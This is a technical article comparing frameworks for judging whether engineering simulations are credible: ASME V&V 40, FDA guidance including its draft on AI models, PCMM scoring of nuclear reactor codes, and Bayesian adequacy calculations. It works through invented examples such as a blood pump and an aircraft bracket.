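| Factor | Levels | Goal for the operation (R = 2) | Goal for the assist device (R = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test samples | 3 | (b) Several pumps, too few for statistics | (c) A statistically relevant number of pumps |
| Model inputs: sensitivity | 3 | (b) Effects of the main inputs | (c) Effects of all inputs over their full range |
| Output comparison | 4 | (b) Measured differences | (d) Differences with the uncertainty of both model and test |

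The model is the same in both columns, but evidence that meets every goal for the operation would fall short on all three factors for the assist device. The makers would have to test more pumps and do more analysis.

Suppose the makers do this work and find that the model underestimates blood damage by up to 25 per cent. The predicted damage is 40 per cent of the limit for a short operation, so the actual damage could be as high as 40 / 0.75 ≈ 53 per cent, still well below the limit. If the limit for the assist device is half as high, the same prediction is 80 per cent of it, and the actual damage could reach 80 / 0.75 ≈ 107 per cent. The makers have met their credibility goals in both cases, but the model is adequate only for the operation.

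### The FDA guidance of 2023

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a team will validate its model with new, well-controlled bench tests. That works for some questions that nobody could easily study in patients, such as how much a metal implant heats up during a magnetic resonance scan. It works less well for software that simulates an individual patient's heart, or for a "virtual cohort" of simulated patients that stands in for a clinical trial. FDA therefore recognises eight categories of credibility evidence:

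| Category | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Whether the software correctly implements the mathematical model |
| 2. Model calibration | How well the model fits the data used to tune it |
| 3. Bench test validation | Agreement with independent laboratory tests |
| 4. In vivo validation | Agreement with independent measurements on animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | Agreement between a group of simulated patients and data on a real population |
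| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Known behaviour that the model reproduces although nobody built it in |
| 7. Model plausibility | Reasons for accepting the equations, assumptions and inputs |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification | Numerical error and uncertainty in the simulations for the context of use |

FDA doesn't rank the categories or say which ones a particular submission needs. It recommends some evidence on code verification, some on numerical error, and some on the model's ability to reproduce real-world data. Leaving the categories unranked makes sense because the uses differ so much, but some categories are more demanding than others. Calibration evidence shows only that a model fits data already used to tune it, and FDA says such evidence often only complements validation. Population-based validation doesn't check each simulated patient individually, so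 a virtual cohort could match the average of a real population while getting many individuals wrong.

The guidance has nine steps, with an adequacy review before and after the team gathers its evidence. In the first review, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient if everything went as intended. FDA recommends sending it the whole plan at this point through a Q-Submission, a formal request for feedback. The submission is optional, but it lets FDA object to a weak gradation before anyone pays for tests.

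In the second review, the manufacturer asks whether the evidence it has obtained supports the model. Pathmanathan says the manufacturer should consider whether it has tested all the relevant features, how the predictions and their uncertainties compare with safety limits, and what the model's limitations are. He calls this a subjective decision that draws on engineering and clinical judgement. The manufacturer then writes a credibility report, separate from the report on the simulation results.

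FDA lets a manufacturer set a goal below the level that the risk suggests, as long as the manufacturer explains why the lower level is sufficient. It expects some factors to be above that level and others below it. In the pump example, the manufacturer might plan to test only a few pumps for the assist device, and argue that the pumps are nearly identical and that small differences between them hardly affect blood damage. If the manufacturer later misses a goal, it can explain in the second review why the results are still adequate.

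This flexibility could let manufacturers routinely explain away weak evidence. FDA staff acknowledge that much of the assessment is "a justification exercise", and that V&V 40 has no way to calculate an overall credibility value. But the manufacturer has to give its reasons in writing, and if it has sent FDA its plan, the agency also has a record of the original goals.

The guidance probably changes how manufacturers present evidence more than how much they present. FDA staff did not expect the requirements for well-established uses of simulation to change much, and thought the guidance would most affect new uses and cases where bench tests are impractical. It sets no required level of credibility for any type of submission, so manufacturers still have to work that out with FDA case by case.

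FDA's guidance covers only models based on first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes pure machine learning. For models that combine the two, FDA recommends separating the parts as far as possible and using other resources to assess the machine-learning part. This works if the parts are nearly independent. If a neural network supplies an input to a flow equation, the team will also need to test the two together, because a small error in one may produce a large error in the other.

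### The draft guidance on AI in drug decisions

FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, proposed a related method for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It was apparently still a draft in early October 2026. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, called it a draft in February, and the FDA drug centre's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed the January 2025 version in June.

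FDA has continued its other work on AI. In January 2026 it and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The updated agenda for the year from FDA's drug centre includes plans for new guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical studies (RAPS, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). But turnover among senior officials has made the pace of FDA's wider AI strategy uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

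The draft takes its first three steps (question of interest, context of use and model risk) from V&V 40, crediting the standard. FDA illustrates these steps with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The model risk is high because the model's output alone would determine who goes home (high influence) and a mistake could kill someone (high consequence).

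Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial. The consequence of a wrong decision is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

The second rating is open to question. A sample will reveal that a whole batch is underfilled, but it will usually miss a few bad vials. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 were faulty and the manufacturer measured 20, the chance of finding at least one would be

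1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent. For scattered faults like these, the AI system is nearly the only check, and its influence is arguably high. The rating depends on what kind of error the other evidence can detect, so a team should ask about each kind separately.

After the third step the draft moves away from V&V 40. It has no list of credibility factors and no gradations. FDA instead lists what a company should describe, in more detail the higher the risk:

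- the model's inputs, outputs, structure and parameters, and the reasons for choosing it
- the development data, including why they are relevant and reliable
- the training method, and any earlier model it started from
- the evaluation on independent test data, with confidence intervals for every performance estimate

Much of the V&V 40 material on numerical error has no counterpart here, because many AI models don't solve equations on a mesh. Data quality is a main concern instead. If a person works with the model, FDA wants the company to evaluate the two together. FDA also avoids the word "validation" for the data developers use to choose between trained models, although this usage is common in machine learning. The distinction is useful because a model chosen for its score on a data set tends to look better on that set than it really is.

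If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add development data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. Adding other evidence is often easiest, but as in the vial example, it helps only if that evidence would reveal the model's mistakes.

The draft also calls for assessment to continue while a model is in use. An AI model's performance can decline when new inputs differ from its training data, and some models change automatically during use. A company that keeps using such a model, for example in a factory, should monitor its performance, decide in advance what would trigger a new test, and repeat parts of the assessment after a significant change. The bracket model does not have this problem as long as the bracket and its loads stay the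 same.

FDA recognises that it may be hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions, so it asks companies to describe in detail how they developed the model. Like NASA's handbook, the draft does not require them to explain what the trained model does internally, so a company could follow all seven steps even if nobody understands how its network works.

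## Nuclear reactor codes and the attempt to compute adequacy

Medical regulators have people read the evidence and then decide whether a model is good enough. Nuclear engineers have used the PCMM to organise this kind of evidence for a large set of reactor codes, and some researchers have tried to replace the final judgement with a calculation.

### Scoring the VERA codes

VERA, the Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications, is a suite of codes for simulating commercial water-cooled reactors. The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), a research hub of the US Department of Energy, developed it. Jones, Hetzler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA*, scored the codes for three problems that matter to reactor operators:

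- Corrosion products settle on the fuel rods and take up boron from the coolant, which shifts where the core produces its power.
- Fuel pellets swell until they press on the metal cladding around them and may damage it.
- In an accident, boiling becomes so intense that vapour insulates the rods and they overheat.

Each problem needs several codes. MPACT models the neutrons, CTF the flow of heat and coolant between the rods, BISON the fuel rods, and MAMBA the chemistry of the deposits. TIAMAT passes data between codes. The boiling problem also uses STAR-CCM+, which simulates fluid flow in more detail but is not part of VERA.

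For each problem, the assessors updated a PIRT, turned the important phenomena into requirements, assigned these to codes, collected evidence from manuals and other documents, and scored it. They used the 2007 table, with its levels of 0 to 3, but split two of its elements. They separated software quality assurance from code verification because CASL had put a lot of effort into the first and much less into measuring convergence rates. They also gave validation against separate-effects tests and validation against integral tests their own scores.

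| Element | MPACT | CTF | BISON | MAMBA | TIAMAT | STAR-CCM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Physics and material models | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Software quality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Solution verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Validation, separate effects | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
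| Validation, integral effects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The largest gap was in the bottom row. Verification was limited almost everywhere, and MAMBA was far behind the other codes, partly because its developers had not followed the same quality standards and were now restructuring it. TIAMAT had so little documentation that the assessors could score only two elements, a serious gap in a suite whose main selling point is that its codes work together.

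Splitting the verification element was worthwhile because a single score would have hidden the difference between MPACT's 2 for software quality and its 1 for mathematical testing.

Jones and colleagues meant to score each code for each of the three problems, but MPACT and CTF each got the same scores for all three. This is hard to believe for CTF, because the same report lists ten gaps in its ability to model the deposits, six for boiling, and none for the pellet problem, which needs only part of what CTF does. Either the four levels are too coarse to reflect the difference, or the assessors scored CTF once and reused the result. In both cases, a manager responsible for the pellet problem would learn little from CTF's scores about how well it handles that problem.

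BISON's score of 2 for integral validation also needs qualification. The code predicted the temperature at the centre of the fuel reasonably well, but the assessors warned that this agreement might hide errors that cancel each other out. Predictions of the rod's diameter, which depend on several poorly known processes, had large errors. For the boiling problem, validation has to rely on test rigs because operators protect their plants so well against the condition that no plant has data on it.

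Jones and colleagues call their ratings of what VERA can do subjective and tentative, and expect disagreement about the scores. Some of the judgements came from few people. Only two people completed the 2017 survey that ranked the boiling phenomena, and one of them was an author of the assessment. Six people, including two authors, then discussed the results by telephone.

The team reissued the assessment, with the same eight elements, as *Updated Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA* in 2018, and again under that title a year later. In the 2019 version, Jones, Mattie and colleagues raised the scores of MPACT and CTF on the boiling problem from 1 to 2 for both code and solution verification. CASL had paid for the verification work after the earlier assessments identified the gap, so the scores seem to have had the effect their developers at Sandia hoped for. MAMBA had also improved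 markedly, though it still trailed the others. Uncertainty quantification remained the largest gap for every code and every problem.

The 2019 text shows how loosely a score can be tied to its explanation. CTF's verification scores had doubled, but the accompanying paragraph still described the code and solution verification as "limited", in the same words as in 2017. Jones and colleagues added a section on how they chose between levels, for example by using the share of code lines covered by tests to help score software quality. They still concluded that much subjectivity remained.

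### Los Alamos and predictive maturity

A formula might reduce disagreement between scorers, since two people who enter the same numbers get the same answer. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory worked on a calculated measure of "predictive maturity" and presented it at a structural dynamics conference in February 2009. As its title indicates, *Predictive maturity of computer models using functional and multivariate output* concerns simulations that produce whole curves or several quantities at once.

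The approach has three inputs. The first is coverage, the fraction of the intended conditions that the validation tests span. The second is the number of calibrated parameters, often called knobs, which matters because a model with enough of them can match almost any data. The third is the error that remains after calibration. A good measure of adequacy should rise with coverage and fall as the other two increase.

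These inputs are better than a single figure for agreement with experiments. The bracket's rig does not reach any of the expected landing loads, so its coverage of the intended range is zero. A measure that multiplies by coverage would then be zero, however small the error.

The difficulty is how to combine the inputs. Take two invented models, each with a remaining error of 5 per cent. Model A has tests covering 80 per cent of the intended conditions and four knobs, and model B has 50 per cent coverage and two knobs. A simple index, also invented here and not the Los Alamos formula, might be

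index = coverage × (1 − error) / knobs.

Model A gets 0.8 × 0.95 / 4 = 0.19 and model B gets 0.5 × 0.95 / 2 ≈ 0.24, so B looks more mature. If we divide by the square root of the number of knobs instead, A gets 0.38 and B gets 0.34, and the order reverses. Both scores move in the right direction with every input. Someone has to decide how much an extra knob should count, because the test data don't determine it. Coverage involves a similar choice, because it depends on which conditions the analyst counts as intended.

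An index like this is probably most useful for tracking one model over time, with the formula fixed, to see whether another experiment improves it. It is much less useful for comparing different models, and no value means "good enough" until somebody sets a threshold.

### From an argument to a probability

Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, calculate adequacy itself, which Oberkampf and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the PCMM. Nam Dinh had also worked on the VERA assessments. The PCMQBN method addresses a common problem in nuclear safety. Engineers can rarely test at full scale under accident conditions, so they have to decide how much they can infer about a reactor from a small experiment. Lin and Dinh think that existing nuclear procedures leave this decision largely implicit and that the PCMM doesn't cover it in enough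 detail.

They begin by writing the case for a simulation as an argument. The top claim is that the simulation is adequate for a particular scenario. Two claims support it: the simulation agrees with the test data, and those data apply to the real system. The second claim rests in turn on three others:

- Relevance: the test involves the same physical phenomena.
- Scaling: the test covers the range of conditions in the application, expressed in ratios that don't depend on size.
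- Uncertainty: the measurement error is acceptable.

The argument then becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim is a node and arrows show which claims affect which. Every node has a table giving the probability that its claim is true for each combination of answers at the nodes below it. The maturity level of a piece of evidence can be a grade or, as in the examples, a yes or no. Assessors give each level a probability to express how strongly they believe it. Lin and Dinh suggest a scale from 1, for a level that is well known and attainable, down to 0.001, for one that contradicts well-known facts.

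They give these example values for the tables:

| Claim | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Data apply | Relevant, scaling sufficient, measurement error acceptable | 1 |
| Data apply | Relevant, scaling sufficient, measurement error unacceptable | 0.6 |
| Data apply | Relevant, scaling insufficient, measurement error acceptable | 0.2 |
| Data apply | Relevant, scaling insufficient, measurement error unacceptable | 0.05 |
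| Data apply | Not relevant | 0 |
| Simulation adequate | Data apply, agreement acceptable | 1 |
| Simulation adequate | Data apply, agreement unacceptable | 0.3 |
| Simulation adequate | Data do not apply, agreement acceptable | 0.25 |

Suppose a simulation agrees well with a relevant, carefully measured experiment that is too small. The probability that the data apply is 0.2. The simulation is certainly adequate if they do, and has a probability of 0.25 of being adequate if they don't, so

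P(adequate) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The method assumes the code has been verified. A software error can affect the result only if it worsens the agreement with the tests, so two errors that cancel would go unnoticed.

### The flooding case

The trial application is a flood that breaks into a nuclear plant's building and disables the diesel generators. Lin and Dinh assess whether a code called Neutrino, which represents water as many moving particles, can predict the force of the water on fixed structures. They accept an error of up to 20 per cent.

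One set of test data covers a dam break in which the water hits a solid object, and the other covers solid objects falling or floating in water.

| | Dam break | Moving solids |
|---|---|---|
| Error in peak pressure force | 3.6% | 5.5% falling, 4.4% floating |
| Relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling sufficient | Yes | No |
| Data quality | High | High |
| Probability of adequacy from this test alone | 100% | 36% |
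| Weight | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The combined probability of adequacy is 83 per cent, which is just the weighted average of the two results:

0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.36 ≈ 0.83.

To show how the figure can be used, they estimate the damage from 60 cycles of waves. They allow an error of 20 per cent if the simulation is adequate and 100 per cent if it is not, then combine the two predictions, weighted by the probability of adequacy. They assign invented losses of $0, $10, $50 and $100 to no, light, moderate and severe damage.

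| Assumed probability of adequacy | Light | Moderate | Severe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 39 | 0 | $36 |
| 83% | 0 | 60 | 0 | $50 |
| 50% | 0 | 34 | 26 | $71.67 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | $100 |

Lin and Dinh treat 50 per cent as the result of an ordinary qualitative assessment because the two tests seem to contradict each other. They conclude that PCMQBN reduces the expected loss by 30 per cent.

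### How firm is the 83 per cent?

Lin and Dinh chose the probabilities themselves. They say they assigned the values in the first table arbitrarily, to express which weaknesses matter more, and that the inputs to the weights reflect their own knowledge. They place the case at the first, "scoping" stage of development and accept that the values will need refining. They also report a criticism that their way of combining adequacy with the predictions is arbitrary, and answer that a crude method is acceptable in a demonstration.

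The weights come from a formula. For each test,

weight ∝ m × E + n × R,

where m is the significance of the experiment, n the importance of the physics, E a grade for how well the experimenters characterised their measurement uncertainty, and R a measure of how close the test conditions are to the real ones. The dam break has m = 1, n = 3, E = 0.1 and R = 1, which gives 3.1. The moving solids have m = 3, n = 3, E = 0.01 and R = 0.17, which gives 0.54. The weights should therefore be 3.1 / 3.64 ≈ 0.85 and 0.15. The published ones are 0.73 and 0.27.

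The grades for E also look reversed. By the paper's definitions, better-characterised measurements get a higher E, but the dam-break data have a higher grade than the moving-solids data. The dam-break data were read off graphs in earlier publications with no information about their uncertainty, while the moving-solids data came from repeated runs designed to measure that uncertainty. The 36 per cent is slightly off as well, since the example table gives 40 per cent for the same answers, though the flooding case may have used other values.

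The quality rating of the dam-break data matters more than these slips. The authors rate the quality as high in the table of results, even though they rate the experiment's significance as low because of how they obtained the data. An assessor could reasonably judge an unknown measurement error unacceptable. With the example probabilities, the dam break alone would then give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70 instead of 1. The next table shows the recalculated result for each change, keeping the published 36 per cent for the moving solids.

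| Inputs | Weight of dam break | Probability of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.73 | 83% |
| Published inputs, weights recalculated | 0.85 | 91% |
| The same, with E graded by the paper's definitions | 0.79 | 86% |
| Published weights, dam-break measurement error unacceptable | 0.73 | 61% |

Lin and Dinh ran their own sensitivity analysis and found a similar spread. When they varied the weight of the dam break from 0.438 to 1, the probability of adequacy ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. When they gave the scaling a 50 per cent chance of being sufficient, the probability of adequacy fell to 71 per cent. They are reassured that it always stayed above 50 per cent, but that is a low threshold for a safety calculation.

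More seriously, the averaging allows favourable evidence to lower the probability of adequacy. Neutrino predicted both experiments well, and the second fell short only because it was too small, so it is still weak evidence in Neutrino's favour. Yet adding it to the dam break lowers the probability from 100 to 83 per cent, which gives a team an incentive to leave out successful small experiments. Reading the second test as weak support instead of a failure also removes the supposed contradiction between the tests, and with it the 50 per cent baseline.

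The expected loss falls by 30 per cent only because the assessors trust the simulation more; the flood and the building are the same in every row of the loss table. The reduction therefore does not show that the method is good, either. Judged by expected loss alone, the best policy would be to trust the simulation completely, which gives an expected loss of $36.

The blending also hides the outcome that a safety analyst most needs to see. At 83 per cent, all 60 cycles come out as moderate and none as severe. But the method still leaves a 17 per cent chance that the simulation is inadequate, and in that case its own table makes every cycle severe. Keeping the two cases apart gives an expected loss of

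0.83 × $36 + 0.17 × $100 ≈ $47,

which is close to the published $50, along with a roughly one in six chance of severe damage throughout. This is the same mistake as averaging over the bracket's unknown load.

The 83 per cent contains no information about Neutrino beyond the test results and judgements that went in, because a network can only calculate what its inputs imply. That can still be useful, since people are bad at combining several uncertain judgements in their heads. The network also makes each judgement open to challenge, so a reviewer who thinks 0.2 is too generous for an undersized experiment can change it and see how the result changes. In the flooding case, the sensitivity analysis shows that the result depends mostly on the relative weight of the two tests and on whether the dam-break data really cover the conditions of the flood. Engineers could therefore check the scaling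 analysis first, even if they don't believe the 83 per cent.

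## One simulation scored under three schemes, and what a score can support

Small changes to the inputs made Lin and Dinh's probability of adequacy vary between 61 and 91 per cent. Grades involve less arithmetic, but they depend on the wording of the levels, the rules for combining them and the choice of target. To see how much these matter, suppose the bracket's designers give the same file of evidence to three assessors. The first uses Sandia's 2007 PCMM, and the second uses the levels in NASA's current standard (2024). The third uses V&V 40, which ASME wrote for medical devices but whose method also suits an aircraft part.

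The file is invented, though some of its figures come from the opening section:

- The model includes the arm, the rounded corner and the bolts. It treats the landing as a steady push and leaves out vibration. The designers did not tune it.
- The vendor of the code publishes records of its software tests. The designers ran a straight beam on three meshes, and the error shrank at the expected rate. They did not test a curved shape against a known answer.
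- The numerical error is about 3 MPa in 210. A colleague from another team checked the input and output files.
- Tests on strips of the steel confirmed its stiffness. Six brackets on the rig at 500 newtons gave an average of 158 MPa, give or take 3. The model had predicted 150, and the project had agreed to accept a 10 per cent difference.
- Five inputs are uncertain: the load, the thickness, the arm's length, the corner's radius and the tightness of the bolts. The designers calculated the effects of the first two, keeping natural variation apart from lack of knowledge, and wrote that the other effects were probably small.
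- Two colleagues in the same company reviewed the work informally.

V&V 40 also requires a model risk. Suppose the bracket holds either a cabin camera or an instrument that the pilots need for landing. The model's influence is high (3) in both cases because nobody has measured anything at the landing load. The consequence of a wrong decision is low (1) for the camera and high (3) for the instrument, so the model risks are 3 and 5. The goals follow from the formula in the blood pump example. The gradations for samples, sensitivity and output comparison are the ones used earlier. The other three are invented. From (a) to (c), none, some or all of the code's features are tested; numerical error is ignored, guessed or calculated; and the experiments cover none, some or all of the conditions of use.

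| Evidence | PCMM (0–3) | NASA (0–4) | V&V 40: reached | Goal for camera | Goal for instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the model | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Physics | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Tests of the code | 2 | 1 | (b) | (b) | (c) |
| Numerical error | 2 | Same factor as code | (c) | (b) | (c) |
| Comparison with experiments | 2 | 1 | (d) | (c) | (d) |
| Number of brackets tested | In validation | – | (b) | (b) | (c) |
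| Relevance to the landing | In validation | In validation | (a) | (b) | (c) |
| Similarity to earlier uses | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Sensitivity to inputs | In uncertainty | 3 | (b) | (b) | (c) |
| Review | In every element | 1 | – | – | – |

A dash means the scheme has no separate grade for the item or the example leaves it out. The PCMM scores are whole levels. The physics score of 2 assumes the assessor accepts leaving out vibration, which is debatable for a hard landing.

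### Why the grades differ

The code tests score 2 on Sandia's PCMM and 1 on NASA's scale, although NASA's scale has more levels. Level 2 of the PCMM requires benchmark tests of some features, while NASA's level 2 requires documented checks of all of them, and a test on a straight beam does not cover the rounded corner.

The rig tests show a larger difference. The PCMM assessor gives them a 2 because the designers carefully measured the disagreement, on simple strips as well as on whole brackets. NASA requires favourable agreement at test points inside the real system's domain of operation for a 2. If that domain is the hard landing, with loads of 630 to 770 newtons, the rig's 500 newtons falls outside it and the score is 1. The score rises to 2 if the designers define the domain as every landing, including gentle ones. The same tests would have earned a 3 under the 2008 scale. A reader needs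 to know the edition and the definition of the domain as well as the score.

For agreement to count as favourable, NASA also requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the prediction and the measurement overlap. Variation in thickness spreads the rig prediction from 144 to 156 MPa, and the measurement runs from 155 to 161, so they only just overlap. With better gauges, accurate to 1 MPa, the measurement would run from 157 to 159 and the comparison would fail. Better measurement could therefore lower the simulation's score by a level under NASA's rules, whereas it counts in the simulation's favour under the PCMM.

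For uncertainty, the two assessors agree on 1 only because the table uses whole levels. The designers satisfy four of the five PCMM descriptors at level 2, lacking only a calculated sensitivity for most inputs, so they would score 1.8 under the rule on tenths. NASA gives no partial credit. They score 3 on NASA's separate sensitivity factor, because they have studied two of the five inputs and NASA counts anything from 20 to 50 per cent as "many". That score is generous, because level 3 also requires them to have covered many of the most sensitive inputs, and they can't know which those are until they have studied the other three.

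The schemes also differ in how they combine scores. Under NASA's 2008 rule, the file's overall score would have been its lowest factor score, which is 1 for use history because the bracket model is new. But Babula and colleagues gave the space telescope's new structural model a 4 for use history, largely because of the record of the commercial code behind it. If the bracket's assessors also credited the code's record, the overall score could rise to 2 without any new evidence about the bracket, assuming that review carries no weight and that staff and management each score at least 2. Under the 2024 standard, by contrast, the first use of any model gets a 1 for use assessment.

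The PCMM and NASA levels are the same whether the bracket holds a camera or a landing instrument. Under V&V 40, the camera's designers miss one of six goals, the relevance of the tests, while the instrument's designers miss four. Sandia and NASA also let a project set targets, but don't require them to follow from a stated risk. Here V&V 40 is the most useful of the three for deciding what work to do next, although its result depends heavily on the invented gradations and on the rating of the consequence.

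### Averaging ordered grades

The PCMM scores for this file, [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], have a mean of 1.83, but a mean can hide differences that matter. The project in Sandia's worked example scored [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], which has a mean of 0.83. An invented project that scores [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0] has the same mean. The first team has a better model of the physics but does not know how large its numerical errors are, while the second has at least a rough idea of its errors. A manager should probably pay for a mesh study on the first project and not on the second.

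Reporting the minimum and maximum alongside the average doesn't help. The summaries become [0, 0.83, 2] and [0, 0.83, 1], and the only difference, the maximum, favours the first project, even though its unknown numerical error casts doubt on its validation.

Oberkampf and colleagues explain that the four levels of one element form an ordered scale, while the six elements have no common order. An ordered scale shows that level 2 is above level 1, but not by how much, so any set of rising numbers would label the levels equally well. Someone who thinks each level takes much more effort than the last might choose 0, 1, 3 and 6, while someone who thinks the first checks catch most mistakes might choose 0, 2, 3 and 4.

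| Labels for the four levels | Mean for [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] | Mean for [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the projects tie in the first row, the Sandia project leads in the second, and the invented project leads in the third. NASA now advises against comparing or combining factor scores, and lets projects replace the numbers 0 to 4 with other labels. Letters would be a sensible choice because few people would average them.

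### Grades and errors

A grade for evidence does not bound the error in a prediction. Barna Szabó, an engineer whose company sells structural analysis software, makes this his main criticism of the ASME and NASA standards. He distinguishes credibility, which depends on whether a team did the appropriate checks, from reliability, which depends on the accuracy of the predicted quantity of interest. A team can comply fully with the standards and still have no figure for the error that matters to the decision. A chart of grades from 0 to 4 would not provide the information needed in two of his examples. In one, engineers must report every safety margin on a spacecraft to within 3 per cent. In the other, an officer has to decide whether a damaged helicopter can fly 250 miles to a repair facility, and needs the probability that it will fail on the way.

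He wants engineers to estimate numerical error from a converging series of solutions, as the bracket's designers did with their three meshes. This works only if the quantity of interest has a finite exact value. If the designers had modeled the bracket's corner as perfectly sharp, the equations of elasticity would give an infinite stress there, and each finer mesh would produce a higher stress. He also limits reliable predictions to a model's "domain of calibration", the conditions allowed by its assumptions and by the data behind its adjusted parameters. In a 2024 article with his colleague Actis, he classed model development as progressive if this domain is growing, stagnant if it is not, and improper if the formulation is inconsistent or the method can't control numerical error. He thinks most projects, past and present, are improper, but on his company's website he gives no count to support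 this.

The usual reply is that nobody can bound the error in many of the predictions that matter most. At 500 newtons the designers know that their model is about 5 per cent low. They can apply that figure at 700 newtons only if they assume that the shortfall grows in proportion to the load. If the bolts begin to slip at 600 newtons, the error could be much larger, and tests at 500 would not show it. Weapons laboratories and reactor operators face this problem with conditions they can't test at all. There, the decision-maker can at least learn from a grade which checks the team did.

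Szabó concedes part of this reply when he limits reliable predictions to the domain, because he offers no bound outside it either. The domain's edge can also be unclear. The strip tests may have reached the stresses expected in the landing, while the rig did not reach the loads, so two engineers could disagree about whether the landing is inside the domain.

He is right about the grades themselves, and Oberkampf and colleagues agree that a maturity level does not measure accuracy. His criticism is less fair to NASA's standard as a whole, which also requires an uncertainty estimate. A project can comply, however, by stating that it has no estimate.

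The reply is a reason to use grades where error bounds are unavailable, but not to leave out bounds that a team has or could obtain. The bracket's designers should report the 3 MPa numerical error, the 8 MPa difference on the rig and the range that reaches 253 MPa, and say that the last figure assumes proportional behaviour up to 770 newtons. Those numbers would help a decision-maker more than any column in the table above, and the grades would help show how far to trust them.

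### Whether scores predict accuracy

Babula and colleagues say NASA's scale is based on the premise that more rigorous work generally makes results more credible, all else being equal. This is plausible, since a mesh study can reveal an error that the team then corrects. But it doesn't follow that a team that scores 2 usually predicts better than a team that scores 1. When they wrote, no NASA programme had used the scale, and they relayed a recommendation to collect data on its effectiveness.

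The main Sandia reports, by Oberkampf and colleagues and by Hills and colleagues, do not compare scores with the accuracy of later blind predictions. They also do not report a trial in which separate teams scored the same simulation, although Sandia found that scores varied within one team.

In a suitable experiment, several research groups would simulate the same planned test and submit their predictions before it took place. Two or more panels would score each simulation without conferring. The organisers could then check how often the panels agreed and whether simulations with higher scores had smaller errors. Using the same test matters because laboratories probably spend the most effort on their hardest problems. If the organisers mixed easy and hard problems, high scores could go with large errors even if the extra work had helped.

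Without results of this kind, a score is best read as organised expert opinion. Hills and colleagues call the PCMM an "expert elicitation tool". Lane, Gorman and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, doubt that expert judgement is enough for first-of-a-kind designs such as advanced reactors. Some engineers prefer calculated measures, but those need the same test against predictions.

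### Credible models in an unreliable whole

Engineers often join several models into a simulation architecture, and even if scores predicted the accuracy of each model, they might not predict the accuracy of the whole. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) is a literature review by a French research institute and several industrial partners. It concludes that the credibility of an architecture does not follow from the credibility of its parts, because errors that are acceptable in each part can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole.

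Suppose a landing-gear model predicts the force on the bracket, the bracket model predicts how far the arm tilts, and a third model predicts how much the tilt disturbs the instrument's reading. Each output is proportional to its input, and each model may be up to 10 per cent low, which its own project accepts. The final prediction could then be as low as

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

of the true value, or 27 per cent low. If the airline can tolerate only a 20 per cent error, three acceptable models have produced an unacceptable result.

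The connections can also fail. The landing-gear model might correctly output the average force during landing when the bracket model requires the peak force. Or it might pass on a force of 900 newtons, far beyond any force the bracket's designers have tested. No rule for combining the three sets of grades would reveal these faults, because the grades describe each model separately.

Barbedienne and colleagues find that existing frameworks, including the PCMM and NASA's standard, have no systematic way to assess these connections. Measurements of the full assembly are often unavailable, especially early in a design or when a supplier and its customer can't share test data. Suppliers may also deliver a compiled model, which the customer can run but not inspect. Barbedienne and colleagues add that the frameworks rely mainly on what teams report about their own work. This fairly describes the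 lower levels, but NASA's top level for technical review requires reviewers to reproduce the results independently.

They propose asking instead how much each model affects the final output in the situations relevant to the decision. Ordinary sensitivity analysis is narrower, because it varies individual parameters and does not show how much a model matters as a whole. They consider ablation studies of neural networks a closer match, but engineers can't simply delete the bracket model, because the instrument model would then have no input.

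They suggest replacing a model with a simpler or deliberately degraded version instead. The engineers could substitute a rigid arm that never tilts. If the predicted disturbance hardly changed, weak evidence for the bracket model would matter little to this decision. If it changed a lot, the bracket model would deserve more testing. The result would apply only to the simulated landings, and it would show only how much the bracket model matters, not whether it is correct. Barbedienne and colleagues do not try the method on a real architecture.

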